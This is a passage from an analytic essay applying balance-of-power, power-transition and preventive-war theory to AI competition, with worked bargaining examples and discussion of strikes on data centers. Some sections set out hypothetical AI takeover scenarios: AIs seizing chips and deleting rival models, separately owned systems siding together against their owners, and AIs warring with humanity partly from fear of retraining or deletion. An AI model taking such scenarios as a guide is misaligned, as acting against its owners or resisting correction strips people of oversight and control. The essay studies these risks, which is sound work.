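After the Soviet Union collapsed, Waltz expected other states to balance against the United States. For years they did little to balance against it, and several former Soviet allies joined NATO, the American-led alliance. Wohlforth argued that the American lead was too large for balancing to be practical. Each potential member of a coalition would prefer to leave the effort to others. Russia, China, Japan and Germany were also geographically closer to one another than to the United States, so a state that armed against the Americans was likely to alarm its neighbors first.

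In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks argued that the usual constraints on the leading state largely stop working once power is concentrated beyond a certain threshold, as Stuenkel (2015) summarizes. This threshold could be below half of the world's power, because a coalition is usually weaker than the sum of its members. If the two weaker powers in the three-power example have 60% between them but lose a third of it to mistrust and poor coordination, they can use only 40%, the same share as the leader.

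Whether this argument has held up depends on whether one counts China as a pole. In 2023 Brooks and Wohlforth still considered the world unipolar. *The End of the American Era* replies that the United States is still the most powerful country but the world is no longer unipolar. *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), from the same exchange, takes as evidence whether states are balancing, rather than how intensely. That test seems too generous, since weak states can arm against a dominant one without being able to stop it. But Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, allows that theorists in Waltz's tradition may have been right to predict the return of great-power politics.

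If they were right, the balance took decades to return, mostly through China's own growth. That is reassuring about AI only if a leading AI would let its rivals grow for as long.

### Why Russell's forecast failed

Bertrand Russell's failed forecast of extinction, barbarism or world government by 2000 first appeared in his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*. He expected the Soviet Union and the West to keep quarreling until the Soviets had a large stock of atomic bombs, and then go to war.

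People still disagree about why Russell was wrong. UnHerd suggests several reasons, including divine providence and the enduring power of conservatism, which Russell, an atheist and a progressive, was unlikely to consider. Some of his defenders think he was unlucky rather than foolish, and put the chance of nuclear war or world government by 2000 at about 50%. They add that he expected weapons to keep improving rapidly. But nobody built a reliable defense against long-range missiles, and leaders on both sides came to see nuclear war as unwinnable.

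Critics answer that weapons did improve, since later bombs were up to a thousand times as powerful as the first ones. Russell also thought existing rivalries were enough to cause a war, even without new inventions. And he didn't foresee the two sides' 1972 agreement to limit missile defenses.

The failure of Russell's forecast is good evidence that the standoff was less fragile than he believed, but not that it was safe. If the risk had been 5% a year, the world would have had only an 8% chance of getting through 50 years. At 1% a year, it would have had a 61% chance.

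His defenders' explanation matters for AI, though. If the standoff lasted because military technology stopped producing ways to win, AI could end it by speeding up research again. If it lasted because rivals learned restraint, rivals might learn it again, given enough time.

### How AI systems differ from states

This history applies fairly directly when the actors are governments, because AI doesn't change a government's temptation to leave balancing to others. AI systems acting on their own goals would differ from states in several ways that affect balancing.

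**Captured resources.** A conqueror of land has to govern people who may rebel, and strong local loyalties have often weakened empires. An AI that captured an intact data center could delete the loser's model and run copies of itself on the same chips, perhaps within hours. It could also retrain the defeated AI to serve it. In the example with eight states, this is the case where four conquests are enough. The loser might destroy its chips or cut off their power before the attacker captured them, but only if it had prepared to do so.

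When a follower steals a trained model, the leader keeps the original, unlike a state that loses a province to a rival. Stealing models therefore tends to even out capabilities, while seizing chips makes them more unequal.

An AI that loses a war might survive as a backup and run again when another actor gives it hardware. Deutsch and Singer worried that a system of many powers shrinks because nothing replaces the states that disappear. AI systems would be easier to replace, as long as somebody outside the leader's control still had the chips to run them.

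States in an alliance keep their own armies and remain suspicious of each other. AIs might be able to merge into one system with one set of goals, which would solve the problem of free-riding. But if the powers with 35% and 25% merged to stop the leader, the merged system would have 60% and could dominate the leader instead. An alliance that its members can still leave is weaker, but it is also less likely to become dominant itself.

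**Speed.** Qin took 135 years to get from its first reforms to its final conquest, and its rivals still reacted too late. An AI leader might need only months. But its rivals' AIs could also notice the threat and negotiate an alliance much faster than ancient kings could, so speed need not favor the leader if those AIs are good enough and have the authority to act. If they have to wait for a government or a board of directors to approve an alliance, speed helps the leader more.

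### Who counts as an actor

All of this assumes that the powers can be counted, which was difficult even in the ancient world. Rome had client kingdoms, and Greek cities had colonies that were only partly independent. Kaufman and colleagues count a group as an actor if it behaved autonomously toward other states, especially if it controlled military force. They treat dominance as a matter of degree, measured by how far one state controls another's foreign policy.

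By this rule, if a million copies of one model each faithfully serve a different customer, the customers are the actors. If the copies would all take the same side in a conflict, whatever their customers wanted, they are one actor, even if they run in many data centers. A company that rents both its model and its chips from a rival resembles a client kingdom, because the rival could cut it off.

Shared training makes counting even harder. Suppose five AI systems each control 20% of the world's computing power, so no two of them have a majority. If three of them learned similar goals from the same training data and would support one another, they form a bloc with 60% that the other two can't stop, even though the five look balanced. The companies that own the three might not know the bloc exists until a crisis.

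Similar training doesn't prove common loyalty, however. Two models can make the same mistakes on a test and still obey owners who are enemies, just as European countries went to war in 1914 even though their royal families were closely related. Two AIs that each want all of some resource would be rivals because their goals are alike. Researchers would need to know whether separately owned systems would help each other against their owners' instructions, which they can't learn by counting companies, models or copies.

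## Whether a shift in AI power would lead to preventive war

A state that cannot find allies against a growing rival can still attack before the rival becomes too strong. Political science has two theories of when states take this risk, which differ on who attacks. In power transition theory, the attacker is usually a challenger that has nearly caught up, while in the theory of preventive war it is the state whose relative power is declining. A change in who leads in AI could put either the United States or China in either position.

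### Do power transitions lead to war?

Organski thought the strongest state shapes the rules of trade and diplomacy to suit itself and its friends. Most other states accept the rules or are too weak to resist them. The danger comes from a state that industrializes late, resents rules it had no part in making, and grows strong enough to hope to win a war over them. He thought alliances could do little about this, because the challenger's strength comes from growth inside its own borders.

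Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They compared pairs of the strongest powers over periods of about 20 years between 1860 and 1975, measuring power by national output.

| Relative power of the pair | Number of pairs | Pairs that went to war |
|---|---|---|
| One clearly stronger | 4 | 0 |
| About equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| About equal, one overtaking the other | 10 | 5 |

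None of the pairs that stayed level fought each other. If this holds for AI, two countries that remain at parity are less likely to fight than two where one is overtaking the other. But 20 pairs are a small sample, and the five that fought did so in only a few wars, including both world wars, so the cases are not independent. Supporters of the theory also have to explain peaceful transitions, such as when the United States overtook Britain. They say the United States was largely satisfied with the existing order. Critics object that it is hard to know whether a state is satisfied before seeing whether it fights, although later researchers have tried to judge satisfaction from alliances and military spending.

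Organski and Kugler also found that defeated great powers usually regained their expected place within 15 to 20 years, so even a world war did little to determine which countries were strong a generation later. A victor with advanced AI might prevent such a recovery, for instance by confiscating the loser's computer chips.

In his better-known count, in *Destined for War* (2017), Allison found 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them ended in war. The exceptions were Spain's rise past Portugal, the American rise past Britain, the Cold War, and Germany's rise in Europe since the 1990s.

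Critics dispute many of the cases. Allison includes Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, when the American economy was several times as large as Japan's. He also includes the Soviet Union, which never came close to overtaking the United States economically. Nor does he compare his cases with rivals whose relative power was stable. If any two rival great powers had a 3% chance of going to war each year, whether or not their relative power was changing, about 75% of such pairs would fight within 45 years, the same share as in Allison's list. Both of his cases since 1945 stayed peaceful, and nuclear weapons are a likely reason.

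### Why a declining state might attack

In the spring of 1914, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wanted a war soon because he expected Russia to finish rearming within two or three years. Germany was gaining on Britain but losing ground to Russia, so the First World War can support both theories.

Russia could have promised not to use its new strength against Germany, but nothing would have made it keep the promise. James Fearon described this commitment problem in 1995, and Robert Powell showed in 2006 how large, rapid shifts in power cause it in many settings.

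Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period, and each values the next period at 0.9 of this one. Receiving the whole prize forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. A war permanently gives the winner the whole prize, but lowers each state's payoff by 0.1 in every period. If the declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning now, fighting is worth (0.6 − 0.1) × 10 = 5 to it.

The declining state's chance of winning a war will fall to 0.3 next period. From then on, its rival has to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is (0.3 − 0.1) × 10 = 2, or 1.8 at today's value. The rival can add at most the whole prize for the current period, which is worth 1. The best possible deal is therefore worth 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, which is less than the value of fighting now, so the declining state fights. If its chance were to fall only to 0.55, the best deal would be worth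 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, which is more than the value of fighting now, so it would wait.

Nobody in this example is mistaken about anything, and both states know that war will leave them poorer than a fair division would. In general, the declining state fights if

(p − p′) × δ/(1 − δ) > 1 − p + c

where p and p′ are its chances of winning now and next period, δ is the value it puts on the next period, and c is the cost of war. The left side is what it loses by letting its position decline. The right side is how much more the rival can give it this period than it would get by fighting.

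The same fall from 0.6 to 0.3 need not cause a war if it happens more slowly. If the declining state's chance of winning falls by 0.05 in each of six periods, the rival can keep the peace by giving that state 95% of the prize in the first period, 90% in the second, and so on down to 70% in the sixth, then 20% in every later period. If the chance fell by 0.3 in a single period, the rival would have to hand over more than the whole prize at once, which is impossible.

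A strong state has less room to bargain than a weak one because it would get most of the prize by fighting, which leaves its rival little more to offer.

| Chance of winning now | Largest fall in one period that a deal can make up for |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 percentage points |
| 60% | 5.6 percentage points |
| 30% | 8.9 percentage points |

Whether a declining state should attack also depends on how much damage the war would do. If the damage to it would equal more than half the prize in every period, a state with a 60% chance of winning should wait, however far that chance is about to fall, because having the whole prize for one period is worth more to it than going to war. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that. Under this theory, preventive attack is therefore most plausible when leaders think they can keep it limited, as with a cyberattack or a strike on a few data centers.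 It is also more plausible when leaders expect decline to lead to their deaths or the loss of their country's independence, which no temporary concession can offset.

### How likely is an attack over AI?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. Assuming rapid technical progress, they set out variables that raise or lower the pressure to attack and apply them to three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same findings.

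The second finding fits the table, though it may seem surprising because most of the debate about sabotage concerns followers trying to stop a leader. A state with the only AGI would probably be in a strong position that it expected to lose, and even a small expected decline could make war attractive to it. It would also have its AGI to fight with. A follower that attacked to prevent a monopoly would be fighting a stronger opponent, based on a prediction about what that opponent's technology would do.

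American nuclear history is mostly reassuring about the risk of preventive war. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program, when China could not have retaliated against American cities. They decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. However, one more nuclear power with a few bombs was a much smaller change than some people expect from AGI.

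Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter as much as AI itself, because leaders act on what they expect. In their later version, Burdette and Demelash argue that an attack is most likely when leaders hold certain beliefs about AGI, including that change will be rapid. The newsletter Import AI describes a resulting dilemma for people who work on AI policy. If they convince governments that powerful AI will transform the world, they may make a preventive attack more likely, but if they say little, governments will be unprepared.

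A RAND exercise supports the same conclusion. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted the American government to respond more aggressively to its development. This would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, which are slow partly because they let officials challenge mistaken intelligence. In 2003, after more than a year of public debate, the United States invaded Iraq largely because of weapons programs that Iraq no longer had. A government that thought it had only weeks to stop a rival's AGI would have even less chance to discover that it was wrong.

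Beliefs about who controls a technology can also be wrong. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military experts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The experts repeatedly treated a private company's capabilities as part of American state power. So China might see an American company's AI as a threat even if the American government had no plan to use it.

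### Would faster progress be safer?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps prefers a fast, open race to a long period of uncertainty, even though the worked example makes speed look dangerous. She thinks most crises escalate because rivals misread each other's abilities or intentions. Unlike missiles, which rivals can see and count, progress in AI is mostly hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. She cites the early nuclear era, from 1945 to 1962, as a precedent, when deep uncertainty contributed to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

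Kreps also expects AGI to help avoid war. Governments could use it to predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and rivals that used similar simulations might reach similar conclusions about where a crisis was heading. She admits that such systems could also make errors, and that leaders could trust them too much.

Her argument and the commitment problem concern different causes of war. A shorter period of uncertainty leaves less time for misunderstandings, but a sudden shift can lead to war even between states that understand each other perfectly. If uncertainty creates a 2% chance of war each year, the total chance is about 33% over a 20-year transition and about 6% over a three-year one. The faster transition is then safer unless the sudden shift adds more than a 29% chance of preventive war. If the yearly risk is only 0.5%, an added chance of more than about 8% would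 make the faster transition more dangerous. Nobody knows these numbers, so we can't tell from her argument which pace is safer.

If two states advance quickly together, their relative power barely changes, so neither has a reason for preventive war. But if only one advances quickly, openness may let the other see exactly how little time it has left. Kreps assumes enough openness for governments and leading companies to follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and the computing power and energy that projects use. But she acknowledges that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by revealing its progress while its rival hides its own.

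Miles Brundage, in the same collection, also thinks speed is dangerous, but because companies in a hurry cut corners on safety and security and the pace of change makes international crises more likely. Yet he expects poor security to keep other states close behind the United States, because they can steal its models. That would make the shift in power smaller and weaken the incentive to attack, so cutting corners could reduce the risk of preventive war even as it increases the risk of accidents and misuse.

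Kreps expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, whereas Brundage predicted that computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Kreps worries about a long period of uncertainty, but that period will be short if Brundage is closer to the truth.

### The American debate over strikes

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought preventive strikes into public debate with *Superpowers and AGI*, a paper by former White House official Jacob Stokes. The paper considers what the United States and China might do in four phases: while both pursue AGI, when one is about to get it, when only one has it, and when both do. It recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

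The possible interventions range from diplomacy and spying to cyberattacks and bombing. According to the French news report *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes describes strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, omits that warning. The arms analyst William Hartung called it reckless to strike data centers over what China might or might not do with them later.

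In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But Iran was already fighting, and neither country hosting the data centers had nuclear weapons. A preventive strike on data centers in China would risk starting a war with a nuclear-armed state.

CNAS itself gives reasons to doubt that a shift in AI power would lead to preventive war. A country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a worthwhile cost, and might sometimes fail. If that took years, its rival's position would decline gradually, and the two countries would have more time to reach agreements. AGI may also arrive without a clear moment that outsiders can observe, so the rival would have no obvious time to strike.

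It also recommends that the United States prepare to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first. Theft looks like a better response to the commitment problem than a strike, because it can reduce the shift in power without destroying anything. The leading state might still treat the attempt as hostile, but states have long been more tolerant of spying than of bombing.

A government can plan for a strike without intending to order one, and an exercise might well convince officials that strikes would fail. But discussing strikes openly gives Chinese leaders a reason to hide their projects, as an announced policy of sabotage would, and to prepare attacks of their own. The United States and China took a different approach in May 2026, when their leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

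### Could a leader promise restraint?

A country leading in AI might avert an attack by making its rivals less afraid of losing. Patell and Guest propose that the United States show in advance that it would not threaten other countries' survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such promises could reassure anyone. Patell and Guest agree that promises would probably fail if an adversary were certain that the United States would gain the advantage and want to use it, but they point out that a real adversary would be much less sure.

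Suppose an adversary sees a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 50% chance that it would use the advantage to crush the adversary. If these chances are independent, the adversary has a 12.5% chance of losing everything. Assume that its chance of winning a war in the worked example stays at 0.6 unless this happens. Fighting now is still worth 5. If the adversary gets the whole prize for one period while it waits, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.875 × 5 = 4.94, so it narrowly prefers war. If American assurances reduce the third chance from 50% to 20%, the chance of losing everything falls to 5%, waiting is worth 5.28, and the adversary waits. Assurances can therefore prevent a war without being fully convincing, provided the adversary was close to indifferent between fighting and waiting.

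Public promises have to overcome two problems, one of which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A public promise binds a government only if breaking it would do the government more harm than good. Suppose that, on a common scale, the United States would lose 10 in reputation by breaking the promise and gain 100 from world dominance. An aggressive government could then make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to punish the United States.

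The other is the type shift problem. A government may sincerely intend to show restraint and then lose an election, or its leaders may change their minds once dominance is within reach. An adversary can learn little from past behavior about how people would act with that much power.

For these reasons, Patell and Guest are more hopeful about "foreclosure guarantees," measures that take away the ability to dominate. The options they discuss include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow and using hardware that prevents AI from having certain capabilities. Some depend on technology that does not exist yet. An adversary would also need to verify that the rules or hardware were in place and that the United States could not secretly remove them.

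The promises may not have to last forever, because an adversary that expects to catch up in a few years needs reassurance only until then. By making them, the United States would give up the option of crushing its rivals, which some Americans would see as an unearned concession. Patell and Guest answer that avoiding war with a powerful country is in the American interest, and that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability rather than for the best chance of winning.

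### War between AI systems and people

People could face the same problems with AI systems that they face with rival states. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who helped develop the Lag-Attack-Defense model, imagines AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, reason strategically, and together have roughly as much power as humanity. Such systems would not need to have a government already in order to go to war. They might form one through online voting and shared funds, or fight a civil war inside an existing state, especially if people gave them work but no rights.

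Like rival states, the two sides would usually do better to bargain than to fight, but Goldstein gives three reasons they might fail to agree.

AI capabilities are hard to measure, so AIs and people may disagree about who would win a war between them. Suppose they are dividing a prize worth 1, and fighting would leave each side 0.1 worse off, whoever wins. If the AIs think they have a 60% chance of winning, they will accept no less than 0.5. If people think the AIs have only a 30% chance, they will offer no more than 0.4, so the two sides can't reach a deal. If better measurement brought the estimates to 50% and 40%, the AIs would accept as little as 0.4 and people would offer up to 0.5, so a deal would be possible. States have this problem too, but they have fought each other for thousands of years and can learn from the results. No one has any experience of a war against AIs, and an AI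 may also analyze the same evidence very differently from a person.

The second reason is that AI systems may keep getting stronger, sometimes suddenly. Humanity would then be the declining side, and might attack while it still expected to win. The AIs could promise to be generous later, but people would have little reason to believe them. The AIs would also have reason to distrust people, who might retrain or delete them after a truce. An AI built to enforce agreements would offer limited help, because people would have to trust it to restrain the others.

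The third concerns limits on a war already under way. Human enemies sometimes agree to spare cities, treat prisoners well or stop at a border, because each side has cities, prisoners and borders of its own. AI systems may have nothing equivalent, so they and humans could struggle to agree on limits even if both wanted to avoid total war.

Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities and a cap on how quickly they improve. In the worked example, a cap would have the same effect as spreading the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 over six periods, because it would leave time for a series of deals. He also suggests making AIs more like people, perhaps by giving them territory, and letting them take part in democratic politics so that they have something to gain from peace. But territory and political rights would also give AIs resources and organization that they could use in a war.

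Goldstein leaves out systems that are vastly stronger than people, because they would lose almost nothing in a war, and a bargain depends on both sides having something to lose by fighting. If AI systems became that strong, better measurement would only confirm how weak people had become, and people's safety would depend on the AIs' goals. The cap therefore matters more than his other proposals, which can work only while AIs are weak enough to gain from bargaining with people.
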